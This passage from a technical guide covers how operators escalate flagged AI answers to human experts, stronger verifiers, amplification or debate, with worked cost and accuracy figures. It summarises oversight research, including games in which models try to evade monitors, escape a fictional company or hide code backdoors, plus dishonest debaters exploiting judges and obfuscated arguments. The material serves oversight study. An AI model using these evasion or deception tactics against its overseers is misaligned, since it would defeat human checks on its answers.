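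Working without the model's answer can take longer, because checking a solution is often quicker than finding one. The engineer might search for a day for something she could have seen in a minute from the model's argument. A sensible procedure is for her to record a provisional verdict from the case alone, then read the model's answer and argument, and change her verdict if she can give a reason. The operator should keep both verdicts. If she often switches from right to wrong on test cases with known answers, the second step is doing harm. Some cases don't allow this procedure, such as checking a mathematical proof, where the expert must read the proof.

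When the expert does see the model's reasoning, it may help to include an argument for the opposite answer. In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, and half first read its arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall. It did improve accuracy on the problems the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

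### Verdicts and disagreements

A review form should let the expert admit that she doesn't know. One participant in the main experiment, defeated by a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". On a form with only "right" and "wrong", this counts as a confirmation. The engineer needs at least four options:

- confirm the answer;
- correct it;
- reject it without offering a replacement;
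- report that she cannot tell.

A probability is also worth asking for, since a confirmation at 55% should not count for as much as one at 99%.

In some designs, the verdict also serves as permission to act. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical AI that takes a patient's history but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A physician then reviews the case, makes any necessary edits and must explicitly authorise the advice before it is shared with the patient. The advice therefore stays withheld by default, including when no physician opens the case.

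When two experts disagree about a fact, the operator can ask a third. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes/no questions and their errors are unrelated. The majority will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. The third expert is needed only when the first two differ, which happens in 32% of cases, so the average is 2.32 reviews per case. If each expert is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right just 64.8% of the time, and the money would be better spent finding a better expert.

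Experts may also disagree about standards, for example whether a flaw that only an administrator could exploit counts as a security hole. A third opinion won't resolve that, so the operator has to write a rule and apply it to every such case. Discussion can help with either sort of disagreement, because one expert may have noticed a line that the other missed, but both should record their verdicts before they talk. If they still disagree, the operator should record the case as unsettled. Otherwise the developer may later train a model on the label as if it were certain.

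### Choosing among several experts

For operators with several experts, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, propose sending each case to the expert who is most accurate on the answers the model is undecided between. This makes better use of specialists than sending every case to the expert with the best overall record.

To find those answers, they use *conformal prediction*, which replaces the model's single answer with a set of plausible ones. The operator runs the model on calibration cases and scores each correct answer by how unlikely the model rated it. The operator then sets a threshold that, say, 90% of these scores fall below. For a new case, every answer that scores below the threshold goes into the set. The set will contain the correct answer about 90% of the time if new cases resemble the calibration cases. The system accepts the answer if the set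 has only one and sends the case to an expert if it has several.

Bary and colleagues rate each expert by what they call *segregativity*. They take the expert's past cases with known answers, keep those where the set contains both the correct answer and the expert's, and calculate the share the expert got right.

Suppose a firm sorts software flaws into four types: buffer overflows, use-after-free errors (using memory the program has already released), injection flaws and access-control flaws. The model's set of possible types for a new case contains the first two. The firm has tested two reviewers on 40 past cases, ten of each type.

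| | Generalist | Memory specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all 40 cases | 34 (85%) | 26 (65%) |
| Cases where the correct answer and the reviewer's answer are both in the set | 20 | 19 |
| Right on those cases | 14 (70%) | 18 (95%) |

The generalist confused the two memory errors six times and made no other mistakes. The specialist confused them only once but was wrong on 12 of the 20 cases unrelated to memory. The new case goes to the specialist.

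She also mistook one buffer overflow for an injection flaw, which the formula doesn't count because her answer was outside the set. Counting it would lower her score to 90%, and the firm should count it if reviewers can give answers outside the set. With about 20 cases per reviewer, some of the difference between the two reviewers' scores could also be luck.

In tests on images of skin lesions, one classifier was right 84% of the time and the best expert 81%. Combining them by this method, with about a third of the images going to experts, reached 91%. However, the researchers had simulated all nine experts. In tests with real human labels for small everyday images, the method reached 99.2% to 99.5%. The best competing method was slightly more accurate, but it needed 50,000 labels from each expert instead of 1,500.

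The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases of a given type and needs a fixed list of possible answers. For open-ended questions, an operator could build a list by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, as when calculating semantic entropy, but the 90% guarantee would not necessarily hold.

It also doesn't help when the model is sure of its answer, as in the upload case. When escalation happens because the supervisor cannot check the answer, the operator has to choose an expert by subject, using each expert's record on similar cases.

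### What a human check costs

Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research. At that rate, checking the 1,000 flagged cases in the running example would cost $17,500 and take 333 hours of work every day, enough to occupy 42 reviewers for eight hours each. On questions as hard as those in the study, the reviewers would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

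The participants were not specialists. A specialist charges more for 20 minutes but may need less time and make fewer mistakes. Measured costs and error rates for specialists who check difficult AI answers are hard to find, so an operator will probably have to measure these itself.

The operator also needs to know who did the work. At least one participant passed the task to another person, which the rules allowed. The researchers prohibited AI tools and had participants record their screens. Without precautions like these, an expert may paste the case into a chatbot, and the operator will pay expert rates for a second model's opinion.

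### Grounds for trusting a stronger model

A stronger model could check the same 1,000 cases much faster and more cheaply. But if reviewers at the usual level can't check the strong model's answer, they can't check a stronger model's verdict on it either. Escalation therefore helps only if the operator has a separate reason to believe the verifier.

Benchmark scores measure ability, not honesty, so high scores are not enough reason to trust a model as a verifier. The strong model being checked has high scores too. Recchia and colleagues warn that people may believe a model's claim to be aligned, or to pursue the goals its developers intended, because they know the model is generally accurate.

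Testing provides better grounds for trusting the verifier. The operator can mix cases with known answers into the verifier's work, including some where the strong model was confidently wrong, and count how many errors it catches. Experts can also recheck a random sample of the verifier's verdicts. Both methods cover only cases that someone can settle, and the verifier may perform differently on the rest.

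A fault in one training process is less likely to affect both the strong model and the verifier if a different developer trained the verifier on different data. The verifier may still have faults of its own.

An operator can reduce the need for trust by asking the verifier for evidence that a person can check. If the verifier reports that the upload change is unsafe, it can supply a file that crashes the program, which the engineer can then test. This works much better for "unsafe" than for "safe", because no single file can show that a program has no flaws. An operator can therefore act on a demonstrated flaw from a verifier it barely trusts, but it needs much stronger grounds to accept a verdict of "safe".

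### Chains of overseers

Another possible ground for trust is that a weaker model, already trusted, has overseen the stronger one. The newly trusted model could then oversee a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain would work. They treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, a model that tries to defeat it. Each model gets an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

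1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AIs gave the better reply. In their model, a game rating is flat until an AI is able enough to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. The slopes and heights of the lines for the two roles determine how well a chain works.

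For example, suppose that a Guard's game rating is 400 points above that of an equally able Houdini, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. If the Guard oversees a model 400 points more able than itself, the two game ratings are equal and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, each Guard faces an opponent 200 points more able and has a 76% chance of winning. Both steps must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is 0.76², or about 58%. With two models in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three must succeed, so the chain's chance falls to 56%. Extra steps therefore help only up to a point. Where the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is usually best.

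Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games and calculated the success of the best chain across a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who benefits from greater ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them by discussion and voting | Both, but the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models have argued | The Guard | 51.7% |
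| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | Mostly the Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The Guard | 9.4% |

The result for debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

These percentages come from lines fitted to single games, and nobody ran the chains. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a failure at one step could make later failures more likely. The researchers also prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and a model trained into deception might behave differently. Recchia and colleagues add that more able judges may have done better in the debate game simply because they knew more of the answers.

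The games also assume an opponent that is trying to win. A verifier might catch far more errors from a strong model that is merely mistaken, because that model is not trying to hide them. The results are still a good reason not to treat a model as trusted just because a weaker trusted model has approved it.

### Verifiers of the same size

For honest mistakes, the verifier may not need to be a larger model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from another developer, assigns a low probability to "1942", which signals a likely error. The score is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the verifier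 assigns to the answer's tokens. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token has a probability of 0.01.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much more capable the verifier was (0.12). The best results came from models of the same size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more on this task than differences in capability.

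On TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words, the correlation was 0.63. The average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in capability and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A verifier that also lacks the relevant fact has little basis for assigning the wrong answer a low probability. With one pair of almost equally accurate models, the score performed worse than random guessing.

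Models of the same size can differ in ability, and in the best MMLU pair among the main results, the verifier was about 15 points more accurate than the model it checked. No verifier in the study was less accurate than the model it checked, and none had more than eight billion parameters. The results therefore support using a different model of similar ability as a verifier, but they don't show that a weaker trusted model could check a frontier model.

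Like a human expert, a model verifier seems to be more useful if it works out its own answer first. When Gorbett and Jana asked a verifier directly whether an answer was correct, the AUROC on MMLU was 0.52, close to chance. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76. On grade-school mathematics problems, this comparison reached 0.90, against 0.62 for the probability score, but generating a full answer takes much more computation.

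Disagreement between two models does not show which one is right, and models that agree may share an error. An operator could use a model from another family to decide which flagged cases the expert should see first, and have the expert occasionally check cases where the models agree.

| | Human expert | Stronger trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every case: $17.50 for 20 minutes of a non-specialist's time, and more for a specialist | More than the weak supervisor but usually far less than an expert, plus the initial cost of establishing trust |
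| Delay | From minutes to days, depending on the case and the queue | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Independence from the strong model | High if the expert gives a verdict before seeing the model's answer, and lower otherwise | Higher if the verifier comes from a different family and answers the question itself |
| Typical failure | Accepts a plausible wrong answer after finding nothing against it | Shares the strong model's error, or makes a new one that nobody can detect |

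## Debate and amplification as the next tier

A security engineer who cannot judge the strong model's whole argument about the file upload may still be able to judge parts of it. Amplification and debate both rely on this. Amplification combines answers to easier subquestions, and debate narrows an argument between two AI models to one disputed point.

### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step as a human answering a question with access to a model. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers they produce together, then repeats the step with the improved model. The improved model can help with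 harder parts of a question, so the human can take on harder questions without having to judge a hard answer all at once.

An operator can also use the basic step on its own to settle a flagged case. In the upload case, the engineer might split "Is this change safe?" into four questions:

- Can an oversized file overrun a buffer?
- Can the program use memory that it has already released?
- Can a crafted file name make the program write outside the upload folder?
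- Can someone without permission reach the upload function?

AI helpers answer these questions and cite the lines of code they relied on. The change is safe if all four answers are no. When the engineer cannot check an answer, she splits that question again.

Suppose she has to split each of the four questions into four smaller ones. She then makes five splits (one at the top and four below), checks 16 answers and combines answers five times, for a total of 26 judgments. At five minutes each, the case takes a little over two hours. One more level of splitting would raise the total to 106 judgments, or nearly nine hours. If she accepted the helpers' answers to the original four questions unchecked, she would need only one split and one combination. Repeated training aims at that saving, but the accuracy of the verdict then depends on the accuracy of the helpers.

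An error in one part can pass through every later step unnoticed. Suppose the engineer splits the buffer question by asking first which places in the program copy data into the buffer, and then whether each one checks the length. The first helper lists 11 places and misses a twelfth. The second helper correctly reports that all 11 check the length. The engineer reasons correctly from these answers that a file cannot overrun the buffer, and gives the verdict "safe". If the twelfth place has no length check, the verdict is wrong even though every step after the first was done correctly.

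Because the change is safe only if every part is, small error rates add up quickly. If each of the 16 smallest answers is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all 16 will be right only 44% of the time. For all 16 to be right 95% of the time, each would need to be right 99.7% of the time. Errors do much less harm when the parts are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. If each of three such pieces supports the correct conclusion 95% of the time, again with unrelated errors, the majority will be right 99.3% of the time.

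There is little evidence about how well people do this. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only in algorithmic environments. In an OpenAI post, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback. The results from people are discouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

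### Questioning a single model

The engineer could instead have the strong model present its full argument, then check that argument at a few points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person can rely on such checks. Its example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker appears in two overlapping sessions. She draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails, and each passed check is some evidence for it.

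The amount of evidence depends on two bounds. The *false-pass bound*, *f*, is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. If the list has *J* requirements and at least one fails, *f* = 1 − 1/*J*. The *execution bound*, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong ends in a pass. A false claim therefore passes a real person's check with probability at most

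*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *f*)

The person multiplies these probabilities across all passed checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. With a 5% limit, the chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time (*f* = 0.5) and the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly. Then *p* is 0.55, and she needs six passed checks, because five bring the product only to 5.03%. But a true claim must also pass all six. Even if the model always answers adequately, the theory guarantees only that she accepts a true claim at least 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. If she carries out 99% of checks correctly, five checks are enough and the guarantee rises to 95%. A careless reviewer who compensates by checking more will reject many correct answers.

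Several small checks can still be better than one large check. Suppose a person verifying the product of two matrices wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a right one at most 10% of the time. She can multiply the matrices again, or run five quick randomized tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

| | Multiplying again | Five quick tests |
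|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong product | at most 6.2% | at most 3.3% |
| Accepts a right product | at least 93.8% | at least 91.1% |

With the same total effort, only the five tests meet both targets. This result depends on how much work the full multiplication is assumed to take. If that amount is halved, the single check also meets both targets, accepting a wrong product at most 3.4% of the time and a right one at least 96.6% of the time. No people took part in the simulations, where a second model played the person. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

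Random checks are also a poor way to find a single hidden flaw. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, a perfectly careful organizer needs 299 independent draws to bring her chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, whereas checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. She may follow up on entries that look suspicious, but those questions count as evidence only if she keeps mixing in random draws at a rate fixed beforehand. The list she draws from must also be complete and must not come from the model. In the upload case, the engineer should use a search tool to find the places that copy data. That search would also have found the twelfth.

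### Searching for the disputed step

Spot checks are inefficient because the person checking does not know where to look. In a debate, a second model tries to find the weak point. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

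They illustrate the game with a counting problem. Suppose Alice, the first model, claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one number remains that she counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test that one number, instead of testing all 1,024.

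Arguments about code can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

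The complete case for an answer is a tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows only one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if the opponent is good at choosing where to attack. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can see who wins a game without being able to judge a professional's moves. A debater who switches to a new line of argument loses, because by switching they concede that the old one failed.

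In theory, a judge limited to quick computations can use a debate between perfect players to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge evaluates a proposed answer directly, it can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, not a prediction about people. Their one experiment used handwritten digits with a classifier as the judge, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the debaters chose the six pixels it saw.

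The debate proposal is a training method. Models learn honesty by debating many times, and afterwards they answer questions without a debate. If an operator has two ordinary models debate a flagged case, those models haven't been trained to debate, so the theory's guarantees don't apply to them.

### What a verdict costs

If each question splits into *q* parts and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, the tree ends in *q^d* questions, called *leaves*. Ten parts and four levels give 10,000 leaves, which would take a person 167 hours to judge at one minute each. In a debate, Bob chooses one part at each level, so after four choices the person judges a single leaf.

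This saving depends on Bob knowing which part is false. If he doesn't, Alice can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains a flaw neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice defends the upload change by claiming that each of 20 components handles memory correctly, but one doesn't and neither model can tell which. Bob may be certain that the overall claim is false, but he still has to name the faulty component, and his guess will be right one time in 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate, so a model might learn to use them without being prompted.

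One remedy is to make Alice write out the complete argument in advance. A 2024 protocol of this kind needs only one human judgment, but the models must produce the whole argument tree, which is usually infeasible.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what Bob has to do. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she cannot find an estimate that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

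With the 20 components, Bob can say that each one has a 95% chance of being sound. Alice picks one and says that 95% is too low. Since she doesn't know which component is faulty, her pick is sound 19 times in 20, just as Bob estimated, so on average she no longer gains anything from her ignorance.

But suppose all 20 components are sound. Bob can give the same estimates, and an honest Alice will be right every time she says that 95% is too low. Her advantage is still only five percentage points, even though the answer to the whole question depends on it. The protocol cannot reliably distinguish this case from the one with a hidden fault, so it rejects a correct answer to be safe.

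An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* decomposition to win, one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on whether the main claim is true. For example, she might supply overlapping tests of the upload program, so that the case for safety still holds if any one of them is in doubt. One stable decomposition is enough, even if many unstable ones exist. If none exists, Alice loses and the operator gets no usable answer, but an honest Bob can still defeat false claims.

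The guarantee has other conditions. Bob may need somewhat more computation than Alice. His winning strategy depends on hers, and it wins on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. Operators should probably not build much on a proof this recent until others have checked it.

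### Sampling the parts

Those three authors and Brown-Cohen have also published a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's estimates with random draws:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob works out how easily errors in her list could overturn the claim. If it is too easy, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, favouring those on which more depends, and Alice has to defend it.
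4. They repeat this until they reach a question that the human can judge.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Checking one statement at random will therefore find a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If she had named only 50 papers, as few as one of her statements might be false, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

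Step 2 is based on *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. The weights in any set of errors that would overturn the claim must add up to at least 1, and Bob makes the total weight as small as he can. That total is ρ, and he draws each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If a claim requires all *q* of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*.

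Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a false subclaim at each level, and one debate through *d* levels exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With two levels and 99 subclaims per claim, the tree has 9,801 leaves.

| How the claim depends on its 99 subclaims | ρ | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a false claim | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
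| Most must be true, and Alice says 66 are | about 4 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| Most must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | 1 in 2,500 | about 7,500 |
| All must be true | 99 | 1 in 9,801 | about 29,400 |

Each debate ends in one human judgment, so in the favourable case 47 judgments replace 9,801. When every subclaim has to be true, repeated debates take more judgments than checking the whole tree, for the same reason that random draws worked badly for the conference schedule.

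Li and colleagues also prove that other rules could not do much better. Any protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs a number of verdicts that grows at least in proportion to ρ^*d*. In the favourable case, reaching the right answer 95% of the time takes at least about 15 verdicts. The new protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and because the guarantee covers every individual question. Bob needs to understand only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false.

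Even 47 judgments per case are a lot for an operator. At one minute per judgment, the 1,000 cases flagged each day in the running example would take 783 hours, more than twice the 333 hours needed for ordinary 20-minute reviews. Debates of this kind make sense only for cases where a 20-minute review is unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that the human reviewer never errs. If the reviewer wrongly sides with Bob in 1% of final judgments, a correct answer will survive all 47 debates only 62% of the time. A second reviewer should therefore confirm each loss before the operator rejects the answer. This adds little work for correct answers, because they lose few debates.

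### Experiments with weaker judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first broad test with models in every role. They used nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and most of the judges were weaker models. The researchers compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it.

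Debate outperformed consultancy on every task, but the researchers acknowledge that consultancy was a weak competitor because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise criticizes the field in general because most positive findings come from settings that deny the judge the source material. A flagged case is usually different because the engineer can see the code but has trouble following it.

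When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, a consultant model arguing alone convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer correct ones. This is some reason to add an opposing model whenever a reviewer would otherwise see only the strong model's argument.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models and gave the judge all the information. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, so the researchers could check every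 verdict automatically.

They measured macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones. Unlike plain accuracy, it does not favour a judge that accepts nearly everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge's own checking, consultancy to debate |
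|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% to 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% to 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% to 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% to 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% to 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected stayed about the same, which is what an operator wants from the next tier. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone.

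Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two. The explanation is plausible, but they based it on only five pairings, and the three that benefited also had the most capable models.

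In the experiment, one independent critique provided almost all the benefit. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. These results do not support the idea that debate helps through a long search for one disputed step. An operator could therefore begin with a strong model's answer, one critique and a judge, which takes much less compute than a full debate. Longer debates may still be worth the extra compute in training or on problems too large for one critique to cover, but these tasks could not test that.

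Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgments, while the weaker models did not. People who began with low confidence gained more, which suits escalation because the reviewer often starts out unsure. The models' result seems to conflict with the three successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, but their judges included fairly capable models, and code and puzzles are easier to check than claims about a discovery. None of these experiments selected questions because a model had flagged them, so the gains on flagged cases could be larger or smaller.

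### Choosing by the structure of the case

The choice between the two methods depends mainly on how many parts a case has and how the conclusion depends on them. Amplification suits a case when the reviewer can list all the parts in advance, has time to check each one and can understand each on its own. Debate suits a case with too many parts to check, provided that a second model can point to the flaw or that the conclusion would still hold if a few parts were wrong.

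If a conclusion depends on hundreds of steps all being correct, and no available model can find an error among them, neither debate nor amplification will settle it with reasonable effort. The operator then has to look for a different kind of argument, such as a formal proof that software can verify, or accept the default action as permanent.

The upload case calls for both methods. The engineer can check the questions about file names and permissions herself, because each concerns a few lines. The buffer question depends on the whole program, so she could ask a critic for a file that causes an overrun and then test that file.

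Amplification has an advantage over debate when the meaning of a term is in dispute. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that a dishonest debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice, but the person who combines all the parts in amplification might. They also doubt that every true answer can be defended step by step. For example, an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail may rest on hundreds of past cases rather than an argument. Such a question should go to an expert with a good record instead of a debate.

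### Errors by the human judge

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made an AI research assistant safe. Much of the argument depends on the people who judge the leaves of the debate tree. Buhl and colleagues assume that a complete tree, with human judgments at every leaf, would give mostly true answers, and that debate reproduces its result with fewer human judgments. If people misjudge the leaves, debate will reproduce their mistakes.

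Buhl and colleagues distinguish between a judge's random and systematic errors. Random errors add noise to the training signal, which should average out over many debates. Systematic errors, such as regularly being swayed by emotional appeals or repeating the same mistake in reasoning, train the model to exploit the judge's weakness. The developer therefore needs evidence that systematic error stays within some limit. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide it, but the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the limit would have to be. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

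Having humans judge every training debate is too expensive, so a model would usually replace them. The developer then has to show that the model's verdicts do not differ systematically from those the human judges would give, including through deliberate misrepresentation by the model. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

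An operator who uses debate to settle individual cases has less room for error than a developer who uses it for training. Random mistakes average out over thousands of training examples, but the customer with the file-upload program receives only one verdict, and a random mistake can make it wrong. Buhl and colleagues also limit their argument to settings where a few wrong decisions can do only a little damage, and a security hole on a customer's server may do more.

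## Testing whether the next tier can check the flagged cases

Escalation improves accuracy only if the next tier is right more often than the strong model on the flagged cases. In the running example, the strong model is right on 700 of the 1,000 questions it flags each day. A next tier that is right on 85% of them gets 850 right, which removes 150 errors. One that is right on only 72% of them removes just 20, even if it is right on 95% of ordinary questions. An operator who had tested it only on ordinary questions would have expected it to remove 250.

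| Next tier's accuracy on flagged cases | Gain from escalation | Errors removed per day | Errors left, out of 500 | Cost per error removed, at $17.50 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15 points | 150 | 350 | $117 |
| 72% | 2 points | 20 | 480 | $875 |

### When a case is worth escalating

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for passing cases from one classifier to a costlier one. For a particular case, let *p* be the strong model's chance of being right, *q* the next tier's chance, and *c* the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Keeping the model's answer costs 1 − *p* on average. Escalating costs (1 − *q*) + *c*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when (1 − *q*) + *c* < 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

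*q* − *p* > *c*

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, so choosing the cheaper option for each case minimizes the total. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a review, *c* is 0.1. Reviewing the average flagged case is then justified if the gain is 15 points, but not if it is 2.

Chow's rule is the special case where the next tier is always right. Shaikh's rule for escalating partway through an answer makes the same comparison, but uses one average value of *q* for all cases. Here *q* varies from case to case, which causes most of the difficulty.

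An operator with a fixed number of reviews, rather than a price for each one, can apply the same rule by ranking the cases by *q* − *p* and escalating from the top until the reviews run out. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between *q* − *p* and *c*, so mistakes on borderline cases do little damage. But with *c* at 0.1, escalating a case where the model has a 90% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 50% chance loses as much as half a wrong answer.

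### When low confidence is a good enough guide

Nobody knows *p* or *q* for a single case. Confidence measures estimate *p*. Most systems ignore *q* and flag the cases with the lowest *p*. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule works as well as the best rule if both rules rank the cases in the same order. The rankings match when the next tier is equally accurate on every case, because then only *p* varies. They also match if the next tier's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's as cases get harder.

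In the following example, one reviewer is steady and the other struggles with the same cases as the model.

| Kind of case | Model is right | Steady reviewer is right | Gain | Struggling reviewer is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | +2 | 97% | +2 |
| Medium | 80% | 92% | +12 | 85% | +5 |
| Hard | 60% | 85% | +25 | 55% | −5 |

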